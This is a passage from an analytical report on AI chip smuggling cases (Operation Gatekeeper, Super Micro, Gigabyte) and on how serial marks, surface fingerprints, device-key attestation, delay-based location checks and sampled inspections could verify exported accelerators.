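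Altered labels kept agents from fully identifying some of the hardware they held. A second affidavit, Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, lists about $30.3 million of detained equipment, including 23 NVIDIA baseboards of unknown part and model "due to label modifications".

It was also hard to tell where the equipment had come from. The agents found one invoice on a pallet and two shipping documents in discarded packaging. The invoice was for an Australian company's purchase of 100 H200 processors, and the shipping documents listed a Massachusetts retailer as the seller. A number that survived the relabelling could have helped the agents trace every board, instead of only the few that still had paperwork.

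The people waiting for the shipment believed that the undercover agent had stolen the hardware, and one of them offered him $1 million for its return. Before anyone paid, six inspectors came to check the goods. According to Fox, they brought an inventory, photographs of NVIDIA labels and photographs of baseboards with SANDKYAN labels. The buyers needed a record like this to connect the false labels to the real products.

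Reuse of the invented brand also helped investigators find an earlier shipment. Records from mid-March, about two months before the warehouse visit, listed 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" consigned to a Hong Kong logistics company. O'Neill reports that agents believe these were NVIDIA processors. No one had inspected the contents, so the identification is based on the description and the companies involved.

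Removing the labels from a separate batch of 85 A100 processors, an older NVIDIA model, did little to hinder investigators because they had an informant. The batch was in the Virginia office of a company run by Benlin Yuan, the third man charged, and an employee there was already helping the agents. One of the alleged conspirators asked the employee to remove the NVIDIA labels, and he did so on 30 May 2025 and gave them to the agents. He told the agents that Yuan had not wanted false labels put on instead, because they might look suspicious.

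Someone put the labels on anyway, and by 3 June the pallet was in a New Jersey warehouse, marked as "Contactor controllers", which are parts for electrical switches. The agents had tracked it from Virginia and knew what it held. A week later they opened all 26 boxes and confirmed that the 85 processors were inside.

Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. Hsu's guilty plea does not settle the case against either of them. The undercover agent's account is first-hand evidence that relabelling took place, but the jury in Houston must decide whether Gong directed it.

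### Super Micro's servers and their stand-ins

In Operation Gatekeeper, the labels allegedly disguised AI hardware as something else. The Super Micro indictment describes labels that made worthless equipment look like AI hardware. The US Department of Justice summarised the indictment in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, published in March 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

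Prosecutors say the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of which went on to China in unmarked boxes. About $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

The buyer then had to account for servers it no longer had. According to the indictment, the defendants filled its warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working physical copies. Some were on display for Super Micro's audit in August 2025, and some of those reappeared for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December.

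Before that inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, and moved them onto the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. These identifiers were therefore on the outside of the server and its packaging, at least two layers away from the chip.

It is unclear where the stickers came from. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the men peeled them off real shipping documents, but the Justice Department's account does not include this detail or say that the stickers came from genuine servers. Moving stickers from genuine servers would be a transfer, while printing new ones with genuine numbers would be copying. In either case, an inspector checking the stickers against a list of purchases would see a correct number on a box of the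 right shape.

The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it worked or what first made investigators suspicious. If the dummies replaced the servers sent to China in spring 2025, the real servers had been gone for about three months at the time of the audit and about seven by the inspection. Prosecutors filed the indictment in March 2026, about ten months after those shipments.

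Super Micro's compliance team had more chances to catch the scheme, because it put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew. The indictment alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and that the conspirators produced false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space. KION, a Californian broadcaster, reports a further allegation that one auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment" at the buyer's expense while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the staged servers. If that is true, the type of mark on the servers hardly mattered in that audit, because the auditor was looking at images that one of the conspirators had chosen.

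### Who has admitted what in the Super Micro case

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists the four counts in his plea as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The first three match the charges announced in March, and the obstruction count is new.

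Sun's guilty plea to conspiracy does not confirm every detail in the indictment. Neither Freifeld nor Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports whether Sun admitted handling the stickers, so this remains an allegation, though camera footage supports it. Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Super Micro's board. Patel reports that his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges and had not appeared in court by the time of Sun's plea. Super Micro is not a defendant. Constantin reports that in August the company denied that anyone now in its senior leadership had known about the scheme, and said it was cooperating with the investigation.

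### From a Shanghai loan to a Malaysian customer

Serial numbers were much more useful in the Gigabyte case, where the manufacturer did the tracing itself. On 30 November 2026 Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers of AI servers reportedly found in Shanghai to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

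The equipment included a GB300 NVL72, a rack-sized system. It was in a Shanghai data centre, according to AFP's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), and contained 72 restricted NVIDIA chips, according to CNA's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

The rack came to light through documents filed in China that described it as security for a $14 million loan, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). Another record listed a GB200 server, from the same generation of NVIDIA hardware, at the same facility. Gigabyte says the racks went to Malaysia under an export licence, that the equipment should not have been in Shanghai, and that it does not know how it got there.

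The serial numbers appear to have come from this paperwork. If so, Gigabyte could match them to a sale without anyone examining the machines. The case would then be evidence for keeping good sales records, but we could learn almost nothing from it about whether marks last, because the trace would have worked just as well if the stickers or plates on the rack had been missing by then.

It probably helped that the borrower had a reason to be accurate. A lender wants to know exactly which machine it can take if the borrower stops paying, so a made-up serial number would weaken the security for the loan. Smugglers have a reason to hide a serial number from customs, but the eventual owner may need it for a lender, an insurer or a repair company. NVIDIA told The Wire China that it does not support or repair restricted products, and it presumably needs some kind of identifier to know which ones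 to refuse.

The trace is Gigabyte's own account, not a court's finding, and it ends with the Malaysian customer, whose role in what happened next is unknown. The announcement came about a year after the shipment, but the rack could have reached Shanghai at any point before the loan documents described it there. Because the serial numbers in the reports belong to servers, they would not show whether all 72 of the original processors were still inside.

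### Other cases

Concern about false serial numbers on servers predates these prosecutions. In December 2024 The Information reported that the Commerce Department had asked NVIDIA to find out how its restricted chips were reaching China. NVIDIA then asked Super Micro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to Fortune (2025). Wccftech adds that NVIDIA was particularly concerned about buyers in China who had reportedly forged server serial numbers. These second-hand reports do not explain how the forgeries worked, but they suggest that the industry knew about the weakness at least eight months before the August 2025 audit at which Super Micro's staff were allegedly shown dummy servers.

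In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers found AI chips worth about $13 million in 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The paperwork described the shipment as computer parts, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Officers inspected the shipment and saw that the contents did not match the declaration, so they did not need to identify individual servers. Serial numbers would be more useful for the next step, finding out who sold them. In early October US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China, but Constantin's brief mention of the case does not include any information about identifiers.

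Among these cases, serial numbers are known to have been decisive only in Gigabyte's, where they established the sale after other documents had revealed the location.

### What an etched mark would have changed

In the public smuggling cases, nobody is known to have tried to remove, alter or forge an etched identifier on an AI chip, and no investigator is known to have relied on one. We can therefore only infer how such a mark would have performed from how the other identifiers in these cases failed or succeeded.

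| Case | Layer with the identifier | Label or laser mark? | What defeated the identifier | What exposed the diversion | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Processor modules, baseboards and boxes | Labels | False labels on top of the originals or in their place | A tip, then an undercover agent | Before export for the seized goods; about two months for one earlier shipment |
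| Super Micro | Servers and boxes | Labels | Serial number stickers on dummy servers, according to prosecutors | Not public, though cameras recorded the staging | Charges about ten months after the spring 2025 shipments |
| Gigabyte | Servers | Not reported | Nothing, as far as is known | Chinese loan documents, matched to sales records | About a year after shipment |

An etched mark would have been most useful in Operation Gatekeeper, mainly after the seizure. The crew worked on surfaces they could see, while a mark on the processor's package would usually be hidden under a cooler. The 85 A100s had "HS" in their model description, which probably stands for "heat sink". The crew was disguising 60 boards a day and would have had little time to remove every cooler, so marks underneath would probably have survived. Agents could later have removed a few coolers, read the numbers and asked NVIDIA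 who had bought the chips. That might have identified the 23 unidentified baseboards and helped trace their sellers.

An etched serial number would not have done much to stop the goods at the border. The export paperwork listed them as adapters, and a customs officer would have had to doubt that description, open the box and dismantle an expensive board to find the mark. Etching the number somewhere more visible would make it easier to check but also easier to hide. A sticker can cover an engraved barcode as well as a printed one, though the engraved barcode would still be there after someone peeled the sticker off.

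Agents with a suitable server could in principle have powered up the seized boards and read the processors' electronic identifiers, but neither affidavit mentions anyone trying. Used or damaged boards might not start, so a surface mark would be a useful backup.

In the Super Micro case, a mark on the chips would have helped only if the inspectors had opened the servers, and by then they might have noticed that the servers were fakes. A number etched on the outside of the server might have helped more. Heat allegedly loosened the sticker's glue so that it could be moved, which would not work on an engraving. The conspirators would have had to engrave genuine numbers on the dummies instead. People who can obtain thousands of replica servers could probably do that, but it would require equipment and planning, and it would be harder to do in a warehouse shortly before an inspection.

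A simpler defence against these dummies would have been to turn some of them on. The dummies did not work, whereas a real server can report the serial number of each of its GPUs through its management controller. However, a large AI server needs a lot of power and cooling, which a warehouse full of boxed equipment may not have. Auditors could have a few servers moved to a place that does, provided that they pick the servers themselves, at random, and stay with them on the way.

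In the Gigabyte case, an etched mark would not have changed the trace, which relied on a number in a document. The mark could later have shown whether the rack in Shanghai contains the processors that left Gigabyte's factory. But someone would have to get into the data centre to read it, and the rack's owner has little reason to let them in.

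## Can a mark be tied to one chip so that a copy is exposed?

A forger needs only the characters of a visible code to copy it, so neither deeper engraving nor error correction can expose a copy. An inspector also has to check something the forger can't reproduce.

### Signing the number

A digital signature is the simplest addition. The issuer, say NVIDIA, keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. It uses the secret key to calculate a signature from the serial number, then puts the serial number and signature in the code. A scanner with the public key can check that the signature matches the number. Nobody without the secret key can calculate a valid signature for a different number, so an invented serial number would fail the check even if the customs officer had no access to NVIDIA's records.

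The signature takes up more room than the serial number. One common type of signature is 64 bytes long, more than five times what the 16 by 16 Data Matrix can hold. A 36 by 36 code has 86 data codewords, enough for the signature and a serial number. With 125-micrometre cells and an empty margin, it would be 4.75 millimetres wide, which is still small next to the H100's die.

But the signature is as easy to copy as the number. If a trader copies the code from one H100 to another, the signature comes with it, and a scanner will accept both chips. A valid signature proves that the issuer created the number, but not that the issuer gave it to this chip, because nothing in the calculation depends on the chip.

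### Photographing the surface

The issuer can fix this by signing a description of the object along with its number. *COUNTERFOIL* (Dhanuskodi, Li and Holcomb, 2020) does this with the texture of the black epoxy on ordinary chip packages. The epoxy contains filler particles 20 to 100 micrometres across, which settle in unpredictable positions. The mould also leaves roughness on the surface, and the epoxy shrinks and forms tiny cracks and voids as it hardens.

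At the factory, a camera photographs a 2-millimetre square of the package next to a label with an identification number. Software picks out up to 1,000 distinctive points per square millimetre, signs the list and stores it in a database under that number. A buyer later reads the label, fetches the record, checks the signature and takes a new photograph. The software counts how many stored points reappear in the same places. If someone has copied the label or moved it to another chip, the signature is still valid but the points don't match.

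Such a system can accept the wrong chip (a false match) or reject the right one (a missed match). Dhanuskodi and colleagues tested 92 memory chips of two models, using one camera to register each chip and another to check it. The cheaper cameras cost $40 each. When the wrong chip came from a different mould, the system made no errors of either kind.

Chips from the same mould were harder to tell apart. In the worst combination of chip and camera, a setting that accepted 90% of the right chips also accepted 10% of the wrong ones. Dhanuskodi and colleagues treat a shared mould as an extreme case, because a counterfeiter would not normally have the genuine manufacturer's mould. It could be common in tracking, though, because a diverted accelerator and the one whose number was copied onto it are both genuine and may have come from the same production line.

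Much of the difficulty seems to have come from the prototype, which used hand-placed labels to find the right patch of surface. When the researchers carefully lined up the same model of chip under the camera, two photographs of one chip shared at least 603 points, while photographs of two chips from one mould shared at most 277. A factory and an inspection laboratory with proper fixtures could presumably do as well.

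The texture also wears slowly. The researchers tumbled chips in a rock tumbler with water and coarse silicon carbide grit for up to an hour. A few hundred points still matched at the end, and most of the chips still passed at a setting that would reject 95% of other chips from the same mould. The paper labels did not survive the tumbler. Heating chips at 170 °C for an hour did not change the number of matches.

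The experiment used only 92 chips, too few to show how often false matches would occur among millions. Dhanuskodi and colleagues estimate the chance of a false match at about 6 in 10³⁶ for two packages from different moulds. The estimate assumes that each point has a one in a thousand chance of matching by accident, independently of the others. Real textures may not fit that assumption, and the estimate does not cover chips from the same mould.

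Liu, Datta and colleagues (2024), in *Chip-Surface Based Visual Authentication for Integrated Circuits*, replaced the fixed microscope camera with an iPad and an iPhone. They filmed each chip for three or four seconds while moving a lamp, and recorded where glossy spots appeared. They made three videos of each of eight memory chips, and later of each of 36 chips of another type. The method's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where false and missed matches are equally common, was 0.0008.

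Liu and colleagues calculated that rate from the overlap between two curves, one fitted to the scores for right chips and the other to the scores for wrong chips. The scores themselves did not overlap, so there were no mistakes to count. With a different standard curve, the rate falls to 3 in a million. This difference of more than 200-fold mostly shows that the sample was too small to measure such rare errors.

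*Nano-artifact metrics based on random collapse of resist* (2014) reports a much larger comparison, using tiny structures formed when a chipmaking coating collapsed at random. It compared 2,383 images with one another, more than five million comparisons in all, and the false match rate fell below one in a million. To measure missed matches, it used 100 images of each of 74 samples. This is better evidence that random structures can identify large numbers of objects, but these structures were made for the purpose and were not the surfaces of ordinary chips.

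### Does this work on an accelerator?

These were all small memory chips, most of them in plastic packages. Dhanuskodi and colleagues also tried ten other types of package, with five samples of each. The method looked promising on most of the plastic ones and on a ceramic one, but it failed on the two with reflective surfaces. On a metal can, it found no matching points. On a wafer-level package, which is little larger than the die, photographs of the same chip shared about three points on average, and photographs of different chips shared about two.

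This is a problem for large processors, which often have a bare silicon die or a nickel-plated lid on top. The frame around the die or the coating on the package's small circuit board might have a more useful texture, but neither study tested them. The cooler would also block access to the texture, as it does with a laser mark.

The laser mark itself could supply the texture. Liu and colleagues avoided the printed text on their chips because the same characters might have the same engraved strokes on every unit and cause false matches. Other researchers have used lasers to write patterns that are random at a smaller scale. *Direct laser printing of high-resolution physically unclonable anti-counterfeit labels* (2022) describes square barcodes with random coloured features, made on films of noble metal. Ten photographs of the same codes were about 94% similar. The codes withstood 400 °C, though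 the paper calls for more detailed reliability tests. *Laser-Scrawled Random Plasmonic Metasurface in Nanoseconds for Physical Unclonable Functions* (2026) reports random patterns in silver that a laser writes in a single step. A chip maker would have to add a metal film to the package to use either method, since ordinary marking burns the epoxy or silicon directly.

Looking inside the package might work better. *BumpPrint* (2026), a conference presentation from October, uses an acoustic microscope to image the solder bumps that connect a die to its package. Small differences in the bumps serve as the fingerprint. A shiny lid or die would interfere less with acoustic imaging than with a camera, and replacing the die would presumably change the bumps. The published summary gives no error rates.

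A failed match is also weaker evidence than a successful one. A chip may fail because it carries another chip's number, its surface is worn or the photograph is bad. Purdue University researchers have worked on this problem, and SPIE's *AI-powered optical detection to thwart counterfeit chips* says that it is a significant challenge to distinguish deliberate tampering from the effects of heat, humidity and ordinary scratches.

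Unlike a number, a fingerprint could still identify a chip after someone has ground the laser mark off one part of its package. An inspector could compare the texture elsewhere on the package with every record in the registry. At the 150 milliseconds per check that Dhanuskodi and colleagues measured, one computer would need about 42 hours to search a million records. This works only if the registered patch is intact and the inspector can find it without the mark.

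### Fingerprints in the circuits

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, uses manufacturing variation inside the chip instead of on its surface. One well-known type relies on ordinary memory cells, which each settle on 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The two halves of a cell are designed to be identical, but tiny differences make most cells favour one value. Several thousand cells produce a pattern that is nearly the same each time the chip starts and different from that of every other chip. Another type uses small differences in delay between signal paths that are designed to take equally long.

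The manufacturer can use a PUF in two ways. It can record the chip's responses to a set of inputs before sale, and an inspector can later apply some of the same inputs and check that the responses match. The inspector should use each input only once, because anyone who has seen a response can copy it as easily as a serial number. Alternatively, the chip can calculate a secret key from its pattern whenever it starts, so the key does not have to be kept in permanent storage.

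PUFs are a fairly old idea and have reached the market. R&D World's *“Fingerprinting” chips to fight counterfeiting* (2015) describes how Verayo, a company that grew out of MIT, put them in radio tags for consumer products. Conditions are harsher for an accelerator in a data centre, which is exposed to years of heat, and Liu and colleagues point out that electronic PUFs are sensitive to temperature, power-supply noise and ageing. Designers can correct some of the resulting errors, much as a Data Matrix corrects damaged cells, but too many errors would make a genuine chip fail the identity check.

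These circuits are meant to be "unclonable", but each design has to be tested to see how well it meets that aim. PUFs would also be hard to add to chips that customers already own. Even if a chip's existing memory could serve as a PUF, the inspector would need a way to read the memory's raw start-up values and a record of them made before the chip went missing. In NVIDIA's description, the H100's identity is based on the key in its fuses, not on a PUF.

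### A key that answers a fresh question

A secret key in the chip avoids the weakness of a signed code because the chip calculates a new signature every time. The process of checking such signatures, along with the state of the chip's software, is called attestation. A developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists the steps for the H100's generation, and they agree with NVIDIA's own account:

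1. The inspector's software generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The server passes the nonce to the GPU. The GPU collects measurements, which are short cryptographic summaries of its firmware and settings, and signs a report containing them and the nonce.
3. The software fetches the GPU's certificate, checks that it leads back to NVIDIA's certificate authority, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked the certificate.
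4. The software uses the certificate to check the signature on the report, and confirms that the report contains the nonce it sent.
5. It compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver.

A recorded response can't be reused because it contains an old nonce, and an H100 with a copied label can't sign the new nonce with the original chip's key. If the registry listed the certificate for each printed serial number, a check would immediately show that the label and the chip's certificate don't match. NVIDIA could supply that list from the public keys it keeps.

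NVIDIA documents this kind of identity for its newer products too. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the procedure for a single Blackwell GPU is identical to that for the H100, the previous generation. In the GB200 rack system, the switches that connect the GPUs have their own keys. NVIDIA says only the signing component can use its key. Some of these keys are in a separate security chip, so they identify that chip and whatever it is attached to.

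NVIDIA introduced the on-chip "root of trust" behind these reports with the H100's generation, so older accelerators, such as the A100s in Operation Gatekeeper, would not have had it. Even for the H100, NVIDIA presents attestation as part of confidential computing, a mode that protects customers' data from the server's owner. That mode requires particular CPUs and recent firmware, which an inspector can't assume every server with H100s has.

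NVIDIA has also built attestation into Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centres. NVIDIA says the service checks the integrity of each GPU daily or on demand. The service supports the H100's generation, but its attestation feature works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin. Customers choose whether to install it, so it can help an honest owner prove the integrity of its GPUs but does little to expose an owner who wants to avoid detection.

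A successful check proves that a genuine NVIDIA GPU with a particular key just answered. It does not show who owns the GPU or which package is engraved with its number. It also does not prove that the answer came from the box in front of the inspector, unless the inspector controls the connection to that box.

All of this also depends on the key staying secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for strong protection against physical tampering, because governance hardware may face attackers with the resources of a state. If NVIDIA learned that a key had leaked, it could revoke the certificate. This would warn anyone who checked, but it presumably wouldn't stop the chip from training AI models in its ordinary mode, with confidential computing switched off.

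### How a delay reveals a distance

Attestation can also help to show where a chip is. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and times the reply. The reply carries the chip's signature, so a different device can't answer in its place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. This gives a limit on the distance:

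maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds, so a chip that replies in 10 can't be in Shanghai. It could still be in Malaysia, Thailand or much of Indonesia. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

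The true distance is usually well below the limit. Light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours, and network equipment and the chip's own calculation add delay. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the circle's radius. That matters little for telling Singapore from Shanghai, but a good deal for telling Taiwan from the Chinese coast, which is less than 200 kilometres away at the narrowest point.

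A fast reply is therefore informative, while a slow one may mean only that the network was busy. A missing reply is harder still to interpret, because the chip may be broken, switched off or in another country. The method can't follow a crate from a port to a warehouse because, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) stress in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, it works only once someone has installed a chip in a data centre and connected it to a network.

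They also warn that someone could manipulate the delays, or take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements. To defend against this, they suggest registering each chip at a specific site and placing many landmarks near the countries where diversion is most likely. A chip registry is therefore useful for location verification, because it lets the check test whether a chip is at its registered site.

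Ping-based tracking is close to use. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take two to four years, but Avellar and Grunewald include it among measures that governments and companies could introduce in about a year. They report that researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100 and that NVIDIA's version will reportedly appear first on Blackwell. When Tom's Hardware covered NVIDIA's software before its release, the company had demonstrated the location feature only in private. NVIDIA's announcement of the finished service, Fleet Intelligence, describes inventories and integrity checks but does not mention using signal delays to measure location. The service groups machines by the site where the customer enrolled them.

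NVIDIA also says that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. This claim is compatible with location checks, which can run in software and use the key already in the GPU.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is much more than the estimate Ansari cites, though both estimates come from the same earlier report by Brass and Aarne and may cover networks of different sizes. Even the higher figure is small compared with the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

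### Compared with a laser mark

| Method | What a successful check proves | Added cost | Needs power? | Needs a network? | Usable on chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain laser mark | The chip has this number on it | Probably cents per chip | No | Only to look up the number | Risky to add later |
| Signed code | The issuer created this number | Little more than a plain mark | No | No | Yes, on a new label |
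| Surface fingerprint | This is the package that someone registered | Under 1 cent per chip at scale, plus cameras | No | To fetch the record | Yes, from the day of registration |
| PUF | The registered circuit gave this response | Mostly design and testing | Yes | Depends on the design | Only with a suitable circuit and an earlier record |
| Device key | A genuine GPU with this key has just answered | Little, as the key is built in | Yes | For up-to-date revocation checks | On NVIDIA's H100 and later |
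| Device key and location check | That GPU is within a certain distance of a landmark | Millions of dollars a year for the whole network | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, after a firmware update |

AI chips are so expensive that the choice of verification method depends more on the chip's condition than on the method's cost. A device key gives much stronger evidence than a laser mark or surface fingerprint, but it works only if the chip powers on.

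When a surface is registered after sale, the photograph proves only that the package is the same one as on the day of registration. If the owner had already swapped the chip, the registry would record the wrong one. For chips already in use, the safest time to take the photograph would be just after the GPU has proved its identity with its key.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen and, because the numbers may be forged, confirming a chip's identity by powering it on for attestation. Combining the two checks would also strengthen another of their proposals, in which an export-control agency picks serial numbers at random and gives the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. An owner who had sold the requested chip to China could put its number on another chip and send that instead. Embassy staff who checked only the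 number might accept the substitute, but it would fail attestation because it could not sign with the missing chip's key.

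## What can an inspector conclude from a matching serial number?

Suppose a US official visits a data centre in Malaysia with an exporter's list of 800 GPU serial numbers, reads a number off a label and finds it on the list. The official now knows that the number was not made up and did not come from another customer's shipment. The match is useful because an unlisted number would need an explanation, even if it turned out to be an ordinary repair.

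An item with a matching serial number may still be a dummy, like the servers prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, or a working H100 with a copied number.

A match is also evidence of a chip's location only on the day of the visit. Tom's Hardware reports that US authorities have uncovered schemes in which smugglers removed accelerators from servers after an inspection. It also relays an allegation, made by unnamed sources to The Information, that shell companies working for the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek fitted out whole data centres in Southeast Asia, waited for contractors to inspect them, and then moved the servers to China. NVIDIA called the story far-fetched.

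The Bureau of Industry and Security calls its visits to foreign buyers end-use checks. Most are post-shipment verifications, in which an officer checks whether exported goods are where they should be. In the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), a "favorable" rating means that the buyer is using the item in full compliance with the licence and the regulations, "unfavorable" means that there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check. A matching serial number is not enough for a favourable rating, because it does not show how the buyer is using the item.

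### How many items to check

An inspector who checks only a random sample needs to know how large it should be. Call an item fake if it isn't the one the records describe. Let f be the fraction of items that are fake, and p the probability that the inspector's check exposes a fake. Each randomly chosen item then has a probability fp of giving the fraud away and a probability 1 − fp of passing. In a large stock the draws are almost independent, so the probability that all n items pass is (1 − fp)^n, and the probability of finding at least one fake is:

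1 − (1 − fp)^n

If 10% of the items are fake and an inspector checks 29, a check that always exposes a fake (p = 1) gives about a 95% chance (1 − 0.9^29) of finding at least one. A check that exposes half the fakes (p = 0.5) gives about a 77% chance (1 − 0.95^29). If the servers are dummies with genuine labels, an inspector who reads only the labels has no chance of finding one (p = 0), however many items they check.

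The sample needed for a 95% chance grows quickly as fakes become rarer:

| Fraction of fakes | Items to check if p = 1 | Items to check if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

For a single data centre these figures are slightly too high, because each genuine item the inspector sets aside raises the share of fakes among the rest. The difference is small. With 80 fakes among 800 GPUs, 29 perfect checks have a 95.6% chance of finding at least one, compared with 95.3% from the formula.

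If an inspector checks a sample of 29 GPUs with a test that never misses a fake, and finds none, they can be fairly confident that less than about 10% of the stock is fake. In a data centre with 800 GPUs, that still allows for dozens of fakes standing in for missing GPUs.

The 77% figure assumes that the check has an independent chance of catching each fake, which could easily be wrong. One group probably made all the fakes in the same way, so a check that misses one may miss them all. If there is a 50% chance that the check works on everything this group makes and a 50% chance that it works on nothing, the inspector's chance of success is half the 95% chance that the sample includes a fake, or about 48%. More sampling cannot raise it above 50%, so a second kind of check would help more than repeating the first another hundred times.

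Even a small sample should have been enough to find a dummy in the Super Micro warehouses. Prosecutors describe thousands of dummies, so f, the fraction of servers that were dummies, may have been close to 1. With f = 1, a test that exposed only half the dummies would have had a 97% chance of catching at least one dummy in five attempts, assuming independent results. Switching on a few servers and checking for a signature from their GPUs' device keys would presumably have done much better.

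### Checking that the hardware works

If the servers are supposed to be in use, the inspector can first check the electricity meter. At 700 watts each, 800 H100s running at full load draw 560 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. A site that never draws more than 50 kilowatts can't be using them much.

Ansari notes that facilities already meter their power, but that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study gives error rates for detecting training this way. Power readings are therefore better for detecting that a building is empty than for confirming what a full one contains.

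A similar comparison reportedly helped draw attention to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought large numbers of NVIDIA chips. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials noticed that the company's chip imports did not match the capacity of its disclosed data centres. Officials can make that comparison using import records and building plans, without reading any serial numbers.

### When the same number turns up twice

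A registry can catch some copies that would fool an inspector at a single site, because it can raise an alert when one number appears in two places. But both items have to be in the registry, either from an owner's report or an inspector's reading. If inspectors have an independent 5% chance of reading each item, they have only a 0.25% chance of reading both.

The chance of catching a duplicate rises with time and with the number of serial numbers copied. If each item has a 5% chance of being read each year, it has about a 23% chance of being read at least once in five years. The chance of catching both items in a pair over that period is therefore about 5%, provided that the registry keeps its old readings. If a smuggler copied 1,000 numbers, there would be a 92% chance of catching at least one pair in the first year. Duplicate detection therefore works reasonably well against bulk copying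 but poorly when only a few numbers are copied.

Compulsory reporting would solve only part of the problem. If every lawful owner had to declare every chip, the original would always be in the registry, and the chance of catching one copy would be 5%. But in a diversion, one of the two items is likely to be in a country where nobody reports it and no US inspector reads its serial number. In that case, the chance is zero again.

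Moving a label from one device to another creates no duplicate. If the stickers on the Super Micro dummies came from real servers, a registry would have shown each number only at the site the buyer had declared.

An alert would also need investigating, because two sightings months apart may be explained by an unrecorded sale or a wrong character in one of the readings. Both readings also have to reach the same database, so serial numbers that stay in separate officers' trip reports can't trigger an alert. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, found that the bureau did not keep all its inspection documents in one central place and risked losing some of them.

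### Announced visits and closed boxes

As Rehman complains, the Chip Security Act would accept "periodic" audits, which need not be random. The Commerce Department could still require random visits in its regulations.

Inspections can be random without being more frequent. If an inspector comes every January, a company that ships its servers to China in February has 11 months before the next inspection. With a one in twelve chance of a visit each month instead, the average is still one visit a year, but there is a 23% chance of a visit within three months of the shipment. The drawback is a 35% chance that a whole year passes without a visit. Rehman suggests adding random inspections to scheduled ones, as nuclear inspectors do, which would prevent such year-long gaps but require more visits.

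Buyers currently get some warning of a check. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, the bureau's specialists first notify the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer then arranges the date with the US embassy and the host government. Some notice may be unavoidable, because a US official has no right to enter a Malaysian warehouse without permission. Shorter notice would have left less time to move stickers onto the dummies in the Super Micro buyer's warehouses, though the dummies themselves were already there.

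The inspector must also be free to choose what to open. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that the company's staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found nothing to substantiate claims of diversion. Some equipment was still in boxes, however, and IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's counsel stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team look inside some of them.

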